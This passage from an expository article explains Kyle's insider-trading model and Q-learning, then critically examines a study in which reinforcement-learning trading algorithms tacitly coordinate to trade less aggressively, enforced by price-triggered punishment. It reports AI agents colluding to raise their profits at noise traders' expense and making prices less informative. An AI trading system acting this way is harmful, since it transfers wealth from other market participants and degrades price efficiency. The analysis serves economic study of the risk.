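# Tacit coordination among AI informed traders and the loss of information from prices

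## How private information reaches prices, and how a trading algorithm learns

Tacit coordination among informed traders occurs when traders who know more than the rest of the market about an asset's value all trade less on that knowledge than they would under competition, without agreeing or communicating. They earn more that way, and market prices reflect less of what they know. The subject has become topical because trading firms have begun to use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and tracking their results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put several such programs into a simulated market, gave each of them private information, and found that they settled on cautious trading and earned higher profits.

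That result depends on a 1985 economic model of how private information gets into prices and a 1989 learning rule that the simulated traders follow. Both are simple enough to work through in full.

### One informed speculator

The model comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. In its simplest form there is one asset and one round of trading. The asset's true value $v$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\bar v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. Three parties trade it:

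- An informed speculator (a hedge fund with good research, say) knows $v$ before anyone else does, and submits an order for $x$ shares. A negative $x$ means selling.
- Noise traders submit a total order $u$ that has nothing to do with the asset's value. They need cash, or they are rebalancing a portfolio, or they heard a rumour. Their order averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma_u$, the noise trading risk.
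- A market maker sees only the total order flow $y = x + u$, sets one price $p$ for everybody, and takes the other side of the trade.

The speculator doesn't see $u$ when it chooses $x$, and the market maker can't split $y$ into its parts. Competition between market makers drives their average profit to zero, so the price equals the best estimate of the asset's value given the order flow, $p = E[v \mid y]$.

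To solve the model, guess that the price is a straight-line function of the order flow:

$$p = \bar v + \lambda y$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price impact, the amount by which the price moves for each share of total order flow. Since the noise traders' order averages zero, a speculator who buys $x$ shares expects to pay $\bar v + \lambda x$ for each of them. Its expected profit is

$$(v - \bar v - \lambda x)\,x$$

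This is a parabola in $x$. Setting its slope to zero gives $v - \bar v - 2\lambda x = 0$, and so

$$x = \frac{v - \bar v}{2\lambda}$$

The speculator's order is proportional to the difference between the true value and the average value. The order per unit of that difference is the speculator's aggressiveness, $\chi$. With one speculator, $\chi = 1/(2\lambda)$.

Now the market maker's side. For normally distributed quantities the best estimate of $v$ given $y$ really is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of $v$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $y$:

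$$\lambda = \frac{\chi\sigma_v^2}{\chi^2\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

The speculator's aggressiveness depends on $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ depends on the speculator's aggressiveness. In equilibrium both equations hold together. Substituting $\chi = 1/(2\lambda)$ into the second one and rearranging leaves $\lambda^2 = \sigma_v^2/(4\sigma_u^2)$, or

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}, \qquad \chi = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}$$

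Kyle proves that this is the only equilibrium in which both rules are straight lines.

The second formula has a neat consequence. The speculator's order $\chi(v - \bar v)$ has standard deviation $\sigma_u$, exactly that of the noise traders' order. So half of the variation in the order flow comes from information and half from noise, and a market maker who watches the flow can remove half of the uncertainty about the asset. The variance of $v$ falls from $\sigma_v^2$ to $\sigma_v^2/2$. This is the precise sense in which the price reveals half of the private information. (In standard deviations, the units people tend to think in, the uncertainty shrinks by only 29%.)

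Even without a rival, the speculator holds back because each extra share it buys raises the price of its whole order. Suppose the asset is worth 100 dollars on average, with $\sigma_v$ = 10 dollars and $\sigma_u$ = 1,000 shares, so that $\lambda$ is half a cent per share. The speculator learns that the true value is 110. If it buys 2,000 shares, it pushes the expected price to 110 and earns nothing. If it buys 500, it pays 102.50 on average and makes 3,750 dollars. The best order is 1,000 shares, at an expected price of 105 and a profit of 5,000 dollars. Between 1,000 and 2,000 shares, an extra share still costs less than it is worth, but the profit on it is smaller than the amount it adds to the cost of the others.

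The speculator profits from the remaining gap between the price and the true value. The rest of the literature calls this profit an information rent, because the speculator earns it by knowing something the price does not yet reflect. Averaged over all possible values, the rent is $\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$, which is again 5,000 dollars in the example.

The speculator's profit comes from the noise traders, since the market maker breaks even. Their orders carry no information about the asset but still move the price against them by $\lambda$ per share. Their average loss is therefore $\lambda\sigma_u^2 = \sigma_v\sigma_u/2$, which equals the speculator's average gain. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) describes the same transfer in a market where a dealer quotes separate buying and selling prices. Even a dealer with no costs of its own has to charge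 a spread, because it must recover from uninformed customers what it loses to informed ones.

Noise traders also hide the speculator's orders. Without them, the market maker could infer $v$ directly from the order flow, and the speculator would earn no rent. But more noise doesn't make the price less informative in this model. If the noise trading risk doubles, the speculator doubles its order, so the price still reveals half of the information and the rent doubles. Kyle points out that this result depends on the speculator being indifferent to risk. A speculator who disliked risk would not increase its order so readily.

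### Several informed speculators

Now let $I$ speculators all know $v$, and let each choose the order that maximises its own profit given what the others do. If each of the others trades with aggressiveness $\chi$, one speculator's expected profit from an order $x_i$ is

$$\bigl(v - \bar v - \lambda\,[\,x_i + (I-1)\,\chi\,(v-\bar v)\,]\bigr)\,x_i$$

Setting the slope to zero, and then requiring that all $I$ of them trade alike, gives

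$$x_i = \frac{v - \bar v}{(I+1)\lambda}$$

which is also the competitive order that Dou and colleagues use as a benchmark. The market maker's rule has the same form as before, except that the informed part of the order flow is now $I$ times as large:

$$\lambda = \frac{I\chi\sigma_v^2}{I^2\chi^2\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Substituting $\chi = 1/((I+1)\lambda)$ and solving,

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v\sqrt{I}}{(I+1)\,\sigma_u}$$

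With $I = 1$, this is Kyle's formula. The $I$ speculators' combined orders have variance $I\sigma_u^2$ and the noise traders' orders have variance $\sigma_u^2$, so information accounts for $I/(I+1)$ of the variance in the order flow. After trading, $1/(I+1)$ of the original uncertainty remains.

The table below shows how the running example, with a true value of 110, changes as the number of speculators grows. The last column is also the noise traders' average loss.

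| Informed speculators | Combined order (shares) | Expected price | Uncertainty left | Combined average profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 105.00 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1,414 | 106.67 | 1/3 | 4,714 |
| 3 | 1,732 | 107.50 | 1/4 | 4,330 |
| 5 | 2,236 | 108.33 | 1/6 | 3,727 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 109.09 | 1/11 | 2,875 |

Two speculators who start by splitting the single speculator's order each buy 500 shares at an expected price of 105 and make 2,500 dollars. If one of them buys 750 shares instead, and price impact stays the same, the expected price rises to 106.25. That speculator's margin falls from 5 dollars to 3.75 per share, but its profit rises to about 2,813 dollars because it buys more shares. Its rival's profit falls to 1,875 dollars, and their combined profit falls from 5,000 dollars to about 4,688. A lone speculator bears the whole cost of moving the price against itself,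 while each of two speculators bears only part of it. Each therefore trades more, which brings the price closer to the asset's true value. They inform the market only as a by-product of taking profits from each other.

Price impact falls as speculators are added, even though more of the order flow is then informed. Competing speculators trade harder, so their total order is larger for the same piece of news. Each share of order flow then reflects a smaller piece of news, and the market maker moves the price less per share, so noise traders do better when informed traders compete.

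The speculators could recover all of the lost profit by trading less, if they did so together. For any combined aggressiveness $A$, once the market maker has adjusted, the group's average profit is $A\sigma_v^2\sigma_u^2/(A^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2)$. This profit is highest at $A = \sigma_u/\sigma_v$, the aggressiveness of a lone speculator. Competition raises the group's aggressiveness to $\sqrt{I}$ times that level. If the $I$ speculators traded as one, they would together earn the profit in the top row of the table, and half of the information would stay out of the price. They don't do this in a single round because, as in the example of the 750-share order, a speculator who expects the others to be cautious gains by trading more aggressively.

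The same contrast between one speculator and several appears when one asset trades over many rounds. A lone speculator then has a second reason to hold back, because a large order today reveals information the speculator could have used tomorrow. In Kyle's many-round version, the speculator's information enters the price gradually and is fully reflected only at the end. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, gave several speculators the same information and found that they race to trade on it. Most of the information reaches the price very quickly, and in the limit of continuous trading it does so immediately.

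Competition among informed speculators can be expected to make prices more informative when they share a signal, but this is doubtful when their signals differ. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews work by Foster and Viswanathan in which each speculator has a different, imperfect signal. Prices reveal less when the signals have less in common, and speculators may play a waiting game, each hoping the others will reveal their information first. Vives also notes a result by Back, Cao and Willard that, after some date, a market with one informed speculator would have been more efficient than one with several competing.

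In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, the speculators all know the asset's value exactly, and every period brings a new asset that expires when the period ends, so nobody gains by saving information for later. But the same speculators meet again each period. If one of them trades less than the competitive amount, the cause must be either those repeated meetings or a mistake.

### Q-learning

Kyle's speculator can solve an equation for its best order because it knows the distribution of the noise, how its rivals behave, and $\lambda$. The simulated speculators have none of this information, so they have to find a good order by trial and error. They use Q-learning, which Watkins (1989) introduced in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*.

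A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning each situation it can tell apart from others, and a column for each action, here an order size. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, the state consists of last period's price, last period's asset value and the current asset value. Each entry in the table is a Q-value, a running estimate of the long-run payoff from taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. Once the entries are accurate, the algorithm only has to look up the row for the current state and pick the order size with the highest Q-value.

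The algorithm improves the entries one at a time. In state $s$ it submits order $x$, collects a profit $\pi$, and arrives in a new state $s'$. Then it changes the entry for $(s, x)$, and no other, by the rule

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x) + \alpha\,\Bigl[\pi + \rho\,\max_{x'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',x')\Bigr]$$

The bracket is a new estimate of the order's value, which combines the profit just earned with the best Q-value available in the new state. Because of the second term, if an order tends to lead to a profitable state, its Q-value comes to include part of that state's value, even when the order itself earned little.

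The discount factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the algorithm gives to future profits. At the baseline value of 0.95, a constant profit earned every period forever is worth twenty times one period's profit, and a dollar earned fourteen periods from now is worth about half a dollar today. An algorithm with $\rho = 0$ would try to maximize only its current profit.

The forgetting rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. At the baseline of 0.01, the old estimate keeps 99% of its weight at each update. These reductions compound, so after 69 updates of the same entry, the new experiences together count for as much as everything before them.

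Here is one update, in the two-speculator market from the table above, where price impact is about 0.47 cents per share. The true value is 110. The algorithm buys 700 shares, close to the competitive order, and its entry for doing so in this state stands at 47,000 dollars, roughly what 2,350 dollars a period is worth at this discount factor. The rival also buys 700. The noise traders happen to buy 1,000. Total order flow is 2,400 shares, the price comes out at 111.31, and the algorithm loses about 920 dollars on an order that was perfectly sensible. Suppose the best entry in the next state is also 47,000. Then

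$$0.99 \times 47{,}000 + 0.01 \times \bigl[-920 + 0.95 \times 47{,}000\bigr] \approx 46{,}967$$

The entry drops by 33 dollars. If the noise traders had sold 1,000 shares instead, the same order would have made about 5,680 dollars, and the entry would have risen by 33 dollars. Such luck averages out over many visits, provided that the algorithm keeps returning to the entry.

That calculation doesn't include the rival's order. If the rival had bought 1,400 shares and the noise traders only 300, the price, the loss and the update would have been the same. The algorithm records states, its own orders and its own profits. It has no model of the market maker's pricing rule or of its rivals, including how many there are, what they want and how they might respond. Other speculators affect it only through its profits and through last period's price, which is part of its state.

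### Exploration and exploitation

An algorithm that always chose the order with the highest entry in its table would never learn whether the other entries were wrong. So with some probability it submits a random order, which is called exploration. Otherwise it submits the order with the highest entry, which is called exploitation. Nearly every order is random at first, but the probability of exploration falls towards zero, and the algorithm ends up relying on its table alone.

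Dou and colleagues make random exploration fade very slowly. The chance of a random order is $e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ counts how often the current asset value has come up before and $\beta$ is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so it takes about 1.4 million occurrences for the chance to fall to one half. They calculate that random exploration alone tries each order size about 1.33 million times. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible asset values (counted twice, for last period and this one) and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries, and each gets about 430 random trials on average. Some states come up far more often than others, so many entries get fewer.

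Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the true long-run payoffs with probability one under certain conditions. The learner has to try every action in every state infinitely often. The forgetting rate has to shrink over time, slowly enough that learning never stalls but fast enough that noise eventually averages out. The environment also has to be stationary, meaning that the average reward and the odds of moving from one state to another depend only on the current state and the learner's own action.

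The trading experiments meet none of these three conditions. Random trials eventually stop, so an order that looks bad by then may never be tried again. The forgetting rate stays at 0.01, so recent luck always carries some weight. The failure of stationarity seems to me the most fundamental, since more computing would not fix it. The rivals are learning too, and the profit from a given order changes as their tables change, so an estimate formed while they were trading at random is out of date once they stop.

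The 1992 theorem therefore doesn't establish where the algorithms will settle, though they may still settle, and the outcome need not be bad. Dou and colleagues write that no general convergence results exist for an environment this complex, and they defend the fixed forgetting rate by saying that practitioners often hold such settings constant too. Their evidence therefore comes from running the market many times and observing where the traders settle.

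## The simulated market: competition and cartel as yardsticks

Dou and colleagues let their algorithms trade in a market with Kyle's three parties, but the same speculators meet again every period, and a fourth group of investors trades based only on the price. In the baseline runs, this fourth group almost entirely determines the price, so the simulated market works rather differently from Kyle's.

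### Who trades

The value $v$ of each period's new asset is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean $\bar v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ both equal 1. Dou and colleagues have in mind an option or futures contract that is about to expire. There are $I \geq 2$ informed speculators, all of whom know $v$ before they trade. Each speculator is an algorithm that represents a hedge fund's execution desk. The fund's research team has already worked out what the contract will pay, and the algorithm only chooses how many units to buy or sell. A speculator who orders $x$ units at price $p$ earns $(v-p)x$.

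The noise traders behave as they do in Kyle's model. The new group are the information-insensitive investors, whose combined order is

$$z = -\xi\,(p-\bar v)$$

They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, and $\xi$ measures how strongly they respond. At $\xi = 500$, they sell 50 units when the price is 0.1 above average. Dou and colleagues give the examples of retail traders who follow chart patterns and expect prices to swing back, and pension funds or insurers who buy more of a hedge when it gets cheaper. In the November 2023 version of the paper, they show that an investor with constant risk aversion $\eta$ would have the same demand, with $\xi = 1/(\eta\sigma_v^2)$. But these investors don't consider why the price has moved, so they sell even when it is high because speculators know the asset is worth more.

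The market maker sees the total order flow $y$ from speculators and noise traders, and it knows how the information-insensitive investors will respond to any price it sets. Whatever the others leave over, it has to take, so its own position is $-(y+z)$. It chooses the price that minimises

$$E\bigl[(y+z)^2 + \theta\,(p-v)^2 \,\big|\, y\bigr]$$

The first term is the cost of holding inventory, which grows with the square of the position. The second is the pricing error, which the market maker weights by $\theta$. Kyle's market maker has no inventory cost. Dou and colleagues justify the second term loosely, saying it represents the benefits of accurate prices, such as attracting more customers.

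### The pricing rule

Substituting the investors' demand for $z$ and setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$p = \frac{\xi}{\xi^2+\theta}\,y + \frac{\xi^2}{\xi^2+\theta}\,\bar v + \frac{\theta}{\xi^2+\theta}\,E[v\mid y]$$

The equation is easier to read after collecting the first two terms:

$$p = \frac{\xi^2}{\xi^2+\theta}\Bigl(\bar v + \frac{y}{\xi}\Bigr) + \frac{\theta}{\xi^2+\theta}\,E[v\mid y]$$

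So the price is a weighted average of two prices. The first, $\bar v + y/\xi$, is the price at which the information-insensitive investors absorb the whole order flow and the market maker holds nothing. The second is Kyle's efficient price, the best estimate of the asset's value given the order flow.

When $\xi$ is very large, the market maker chooses a price almost entirely to match buyers with sellers, and what the order flow reveals about the asset hardly affects that price. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the information-insensitive investors drop out, and the market maker has to absorb the order flow whatever price it sets. Its only remaining aim is to reduce the pricing error, so the price approaches $E[v\mid y]$ and the market approaches Kyle's model.

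Since the best estimate is itself a straight line in $y$, with some slope $\gamma$, the price is too:

$$p = \bar v + \lambda y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\xi + \theta\gamma}{\xi^2+\theta}$$

At the baseline values, $\xi = 500$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the weight on the efficient price is 0.1 divided by 250,000.1, or about four parts in ten million. Price impact is therefore almost exactly $1/\xi = 0.002$, however the speculators behave. The baseline simulation almost entirely lacks the link between aggressiveness and $\lambda$ in Kyle's model.

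The two weights are equal where $\xi^2 = \theta$, which is at a $\xi$ of about 0.32 when $\theta = 0.1$. Dou and colleagues compare $\xi = 500$ with $\xi = 5$. Even at $\xi = 5$, their formula gives the efficient price a weight of only 0.4%, although they present this value as a market in which information-insensitive investors barely matter and the market maker concentrates on discovering the asset's value. Price impact is still about $1/\xi$, now 0.2. Every order therefore moves the price a hundred times as far as at $\xi = 500$, so speculators trade about a hundredth as much, and a noise order of a given size becomes a hundred times larger relative to theirs. A run with $\xi = 5$ and $\sigma_u = 0.1$ is then almost the same as one with $\xi = 500$ and $\sigma_u = 10$, with all the quantities divided by a hundred. Lowering $\xi$ to 5 thus tests the effect of more noise much more than it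 tests Kyle's pricing. The 2023 version also lists runs with $\xi$ down to zero, where the efficient price does dominate.

The market maker doesn't know $\xi$ or $\gamma$ at the start, so it estimates them from the last 10,000 periods of values, prices and order flows. Every period, it fits one straight line relating the information-insensitive investors' orders to the price and another relating the asset's value to the order flow $y$, then puts the estimated slopes into the formula for $\lambda$. The first line is easy to estimate because these investors follow it exactly, and at $\xi = 500$ its slope almost entirely determines $\lambda$. Dou and colleagues report that their results also hold when the market maker uses Q-learning.

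### What the algorithms see and what they may do

A Q-learning table has a finite number of rows and columns, so Dou and colleagues replace each continuous quantity with a grid. For the asset's value, they use ten equally likely points, which lie 0.13, 0.39, 0.67, 1.04 and 1.64 above and below the average. The points have a standard deviation of 0.938, compared with 1 for the normal distribution they approximate.

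A speculator's state contains the current asset value, which is its private information, and last period's price and asset value. The speculator can use last period's price and value together to estimate roughly how aggressively everyone traded, but it couldn't do this with either one alone. In the baseline market with two speculators, for example, a price 0.6 above average could come from competitors trading an asset worth 0.9 more than average or from a cartel trading one worth 1.2 more. Dou and colleagues deliberately kept the memory this short. They report that longer histories, or a record of past order flows, made the algorithms coordinate better and earn more.

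The algorithms choose from a grid of 15 equally spaced order sizes. The grid covers the range between the order a cartel member would submit and the order a competitor would submit, plus 10% of that range at each end. When the value is 1 above average, these two orders are 125 and about 167 units, so the algorithms choose between 121 and 171 units in steps of about 3.6. They can't sell the asset when it is worth more than average, stay out of the market, or submit orders far larger than a competitor's. Dou and colleagues have in effect solved the model beforehand and let the algorithms search only between the two theoretical answers and slightly beyond them.

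The grid of 31 prices is built similarly, with extra room at both ends for the noise traders' orders. If its bounds are set separately for each asset value, then at low noise an asset worth 1 above average has recorded prices from about 0.48 to 0.68 above average, in steps of 0.0067. When one speculator raises its order by one step, the price rises by 0.0071, just enough to change the recorded price. Dou and colleagues chose about twice as many prices as orders so that such changes would be recorded. At high noise, the same 31 points cover a range nearly six times as wide, and a one-step change in an order will often leave the recorded price unchanged.

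Every algorithm begins with a table that shows what each order would earn forever if rivals always picked their orders at random from the grid and noise traders did not trade. Against such rivals, a larger order within the permitted range always earns more, so the starting table ranks the most aggressive order first in every row. Any caution the algorithms show therefore develops after they start trading.

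The baseline settings are these:

| Setting | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Informed speculators, $I$ | 2 |
| Strength of information-insensitive investors, $\xi$ | 500 |
| Noise trading risk, $\sigma_u$ | 0.1 (low) or 100 (high) |
| Weight on pricing error, $\theta$ | 0.1 |
| Discount factor, $\rho$ | 0.95 |
| Forgetting rate, $\alpha$ | 0.01 |
| Speed at which exploration fades, $\beta$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
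| Order sizes, prices, asset values | 15, 31, 10 |
| Market maker's memory | 10,000 periods |
| Sessions per experiment | 1,000 |

The two noise levels differ by a factor of a thousand. With a price impact of 0.002, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.0002 in the quiet market and by 0.2 in the noisy one. Dou and colleagues also vary one setting at a time, testing noise levels from about 0.007 to 148, up to nine speculators, and discount factors as low as 0.05.

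### Running the market until it settles

One period of the simulation runs as follows.

1. Each speculator independently explores or exploits, with the slowly fading chance of exploration described earlier, and submits an order.
2. The noise traders' order arrives, drawn at random.
3. The market maker re-estimates its pricing rule from its records, sees the total order flow and sets the price.
4. The information-insensitive investors trade at that price, and each speculator collects its profit.
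5. The computer draws the next asset's value. The speculators are now in a new state, and each updates the one table entry for the state and order it has just left behind.

The speculators keep separate tables, but they share the same learning rule and, in the baseline, the same settings.

A session ends when no speculator's strategy has changed for a million periods in a row. A strategy is the set of orders with the highest Q-value in each row of the table. The Q-values keep changing, but the trader's behaviour stays the same as long as the same order ranks highest in each row. The required stretch is ten times as long as in the earlier experiments with price-setting algorithms by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), which served as a model for the design. Depending on the settings, a session takes between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. A full experiment of 1,000 sessions can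 take six hours on 400 processor cores.

However, the rule provides no evidence about table rows that the market never reaches. A table has 3,100 rows, one for each combination of last price, last value and current value, and a row can change only when the market visits that state. Once exploration has died out, rows for prices that no longer occur stay as they are, even if their orders are poor. A million quiet periods are therefore strong evidence only that the traders' usual behaviour has settled.

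Once the traders have settled, the simulation continues in order to measure their profits. According to the 2023 version, Dou and colleagues average profits over 100,000 further periods and calculate what competitors and a cartel would have earned on the same asset values and noise orders. They also draw the random numbers in advance and use the same set in every experiment, so that a difference between two experiments can't come from different random draws.

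### The two benchmarks

The first yardstick is the non-collusive equilibrium, in which each speculator maximises its current profit given what the others do. The second is the perfect cartel, in which the speculators trade as a single monopolist would and split the order equally. For a given price impact, the order each speculator submits is

$$x^N = \frac{v-\bar v}{(I+1)\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^M = \frac{v-\bar v}{2I\lambda}$$

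where $N$ stands for the non-collusive equilibrium and $M$ for the cartel. The first is the competitive order derived in the previous section. The second is a lone speculator's order divided by $I$.

Suppose there are two speculators, the price impact is 0.002 and the asset is worth 1 more than average. If the speculators compete, each orders $1/(3\times0.002)$, or about 167 units. Their combined 333 units push the expected price two-thirds of the way to the asset's value, so each speculator earns 0.333 per unit, or 55.6 in total. If they form a cartel, each orders 125 units, a quarter less. The expected price then rises only halfway, and each earns 0.5 per unit, or 62.5 in total.

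However, neither speculator can rely on the other to keep ordering 125 units. If speculator B orders 125 units, speculator A's expected profit from an order of $x$ is $(1 - 0.002\,(x+125))\,x$, which is highest at $x = 187.5$. This order raises A's profit by 7.8, from 62.5 to 70.3. B's profit falls by 15.6, to 46.9, because the higher price cuts the profit on every unit B buys and B gets no extra units. An order of 187.5 is outside the simulation's grid, but the largest permitted order, about 171 units, earns A nearly as much and reduces B's profit somewhat less.

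| Outcome | A's order | B's order | Expected price above average | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 166.7 | 166.7 | 0.667 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Perfect cartel | 125 | 125 | 0.500 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A breaks ranks, any order allowed | 187.5 | 125 | 0.625 | 70.3 | 46.9 |
| A breaks ranks, within the grid | 170.8 | 125 | 0.592 | 69.8 | 51.0 |

With price impact fixed, this is the textbook Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Here the speculators each choose how much to buy, and the total determines the margin left on each share. As in Cournot's model, each can gain by ordering more than its cartel share, but their combined profit falls if both do.

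### Normalised profit

To place the algorithms between the benchmarks, Dou and colleagues compute the normalised profit

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi$ is the speculators' average profit and $\pi^N$ and $\pi^M$ are the average profits in the two benchmarks. Competitors score 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1.

The worked example assumed a value 1 above average, but the simulation draws the value from all ten points of the grid. Both the order and the margin per unit are proportional to the distance between the value and the average, so profit is proportional to the square of that distance. The square averages $0.938^2 = 0.88$ over the grid, so competitors should earn $55.6 \times 0.88 = 48.9$ per period and cartel members $62.5 \times 0.88 = 55.0$. Noise traders' orders average zero, so they don't change either figure.

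At low noise, Dou and colleagues report a $\Delta$ of about 0.75 and profits about 10% above the non-collusive benchmark. On this arithmetic, a $\Delta$ of 0.75 means a profit of 53.5, which is 9.4% above the benchmark of 48.9. They also report an average profit of approximately 54 per speculator, which is consistent with 53.5 after rounding. But the two benchmarks are only 6.1 apart, so rounding the profit changes $\Delta$ noticeably. A profit of exactly 54 would put $\Delta$ at 0.84.

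$\Delta$ alone does not show how narrow this range is, and the same $\Delta$ can represent quite different amounts of money depending on the number of speculators. With two speculators and a fixed price impact, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do. The range widens as speculators are added, because competition then eliminates more of the profit. A cartel of three earns a third more than three competitors, and a cartel of five earns 80% more than five competitors.

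$\Delta$ can also be high when orders are well above the cartel's level. Joint profit hardly changes near its peak, so as the speculators move from the cartel's order towards the competitive one, they lose little profit at first and the most at the end. If both order 146 units, midway between 125 and 167, they score 0.75, the figure Dou and colleagues report.

Suppose that the two algorithms had learned nothing, and each held a table of orders picked at random from the grid. Their orders would average 146 units, the middle of the grid, and their average $\Delta$, calculated over the 15 order sizes, would be 0.68. In the 2023 version, Dou and colleagues treated a negative $\Delta$ as the sign that the algorithms had failed to learn. That test would miss the failure on this grid, because the average $\Delta$ from random orders is positive and high enough to look rather successful.

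A high $\Delta$ therefore rules out that the traders have learned to compete, but it can't establish that they have learned to coordinate. The grid contains orders very close to the competitive one, the starting table favours large orders, and an algorithm facing a rival at 146 units could earn more right away by ordering as much as the grid allows. If each trader had found its most profitable current order, orders would rise to about 167 units and the score would fall to near zero. The traders may order less because they have good reason to expect that a larger order today will reduce later profits, or because they wrongly estimate what larger orders earn, and both can produce the same score. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter has to disturb a settled market and watch what the traders do next.

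### How the paper changed

The paper has been through several versions, and figures from one don't always apply to another. In an October abstract, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) attributed the speculators' extra profits to "punishment threat" and "biased learning". The full version of November 2023 has the same basic market, order grid and forgetting rate as the later one, but calls the fourth group a "preferred-habitat investor", someone who sticks to one kind of asset. Its algorithms explored for a much shorter time, with $\beta$ at $10^{-5}$, twenty times the later value. Sessions settled after 2 million to 10 billion periods.

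In that version the state held only last period's price and the current value. The algorithms had no record of the previous asset's value, so they could not compare it with last period's price. Yet at low noise the average $\Delta$ was about 0.73, close to the later version's 0.75. Exploration also changed between the versions, so comparing the two averages doesn't isolate the effect of remembering the previous value, but that memory can't have been essential to a high score.

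By July 2024, when the paper went to a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Dou and colleagues had added mispricing to the outcomes in the abstract. In the March 2025 draft, they used the name "information-insensitive investors" and had put the previous asset's value into the state. They called the same bias "over-pruning bias" in that draft's abstract and "self-confirming bias" in its introduction, where they also attributed it to high forgetting rates. In the NBER working paper of July 2025, they settled on "over-pruning" and emphasized that exploitation treats good and bad luck differently.

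NBER working papers circulate for comment without peer review. In April 2026, the economics index IDEAS still listed only a working paper version of the study by Dou and colleagues. In August 2026, Dou's own page listed the paper, dated July 2025, as "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Review*. The journal's editors had asked for a revised version but had not yet accepted one.

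## Cautious trading enforced by watching prices

A speculator may trade less today because a larger order would reduce its later profit. The larger order can only have that effect if other speculators react to it. They can't see each other's trades, but they can see the price, which noise traders also move.

Cartels of producers face the same difficulty. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that choose how much to produce but can't see one another's output. When the price is low, they can't tell whether another firm overproduced or demand was weak. They can still keep output down if each produces a restrained quantity as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If the price falls below that level, they all produce the competitive quantity for a fixed number of periods and then return to restraint. A firm that overproduces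 makes such a price war more likely and loses profit in it along with everyone else.

In this equilibrium no firm ever overproduces, and every firm knows that. The firms must still start a price war whenever demand is weak enough to make the price low. If they ignored low prices because they knew nobody had overproduced, a firm could overproduce without being punished.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) found in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* that the most profitable scheme of this kind needs only two modes of behaviour, one as cooperative and the other as punishing as the firms' self-interest allows. Firms use the price to determine which mode comes next, and they gain nothing by matching the punishment to the size of the price drop.

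### The same rule for speculators

Dou and colleagues carry this over to trading. The direction reverses, because speculators who know that an asset is worth more than average are buyers, and a buyer who orders too much pushes the price up. Once the period is over, everyone knows what the asset was worth, so the speculators can compare the price with what it should have been if all of them had been cautious. For an asset worth more than average, the threshold is

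$$q_+(v) = E[\,p \mid v, \text{all cautious}\,] + \omega\lambda\sigma_u$$

A noise order of one standard deviation moves the price by $\lambda\sigma_u$, so $\omega$ measures the speculators' tolerance in standard deviations of noise. For an asset worth less than average, the threshold lies the same distance below the expected price.

If the price is beyond the threshold, a punishment starts in the next period with probability $\eta$. During a punishment, all speculators trade as they would in the non-collusive equilibrium. The punishment continues into each further period with the same probability $\eta$ and lasts at most $T$ periods.

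The choice of $\omega$ involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed deviations. Suppose that two speculators each order the cartel's 125 units, and one then raises its order by 40 to 165, just below the competitive order of 167. At the baseline price impact of 0.002, the price rises by 0.08. The extra 40 units equal 400 standard deviations of noise when the noise trading risk $\sigma_u$ is 0.1, but only 0.4 when $\sigma_u$ is 100.

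| Threshold $\omega$ | False alarms, per period | Deviation caught, $\sigma_u = 0.1$ | Deviation caught, $\sigma_u = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | practically always | 46% |
| 1 | 16% | practically always | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | practically always | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.13% | practically always | 0.5% |

In the noisy market, a threshold tight enough to catch deviations regularly also triggers punishment when no one has deviated, more than half as often as when someone has. A loose threshold rarely triggers punishment in either case.

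In the quiet market, a threshold of 50 standard deviations would not deter small deviations, even though it would never raise a false alarm and would catch every 40-unit deviation. It equals only 5 units there, so the two speculators could each add 2 units in every period without any risk. To prevent this, even the smallest extra order has to raise the chance of punishment noticeably, so ordinary noise must sometimes reach the threshold. Dou and colleagues make the same point about statistical tests, which have little power if they almost never raise a false alarm. They therefore cap $\omega$. At a cap of 8, the false-alarm rate is already below one in a quadrillion.

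They also fitted the scheme to their quiet-market simulation, with $T = 2$, $\omega = 2.826$ and $\eta = 0.327$. These values make it possible to check what keeps an order at 146 units, the level at which the normalised profit $\Delta$ is 0.75. For an asset worth 1 above average, a speculator who goes slightly above 146 gains 0.125 per extra unit. The chance of crossing the threshold rises at a rate of 0.074 per unit, which is the height of the normal curve at 2.826 divided by $\sigma_u$. Each period of competition reduces a speculator's average profit from 53.5 to 48.9, or by 4.6, so the expected cost of crossing is

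$$0.95 \times 0.327 \times 4.6 + 0.95^2 \times 0.327^2 \times 4.6 \approx 1.9$$

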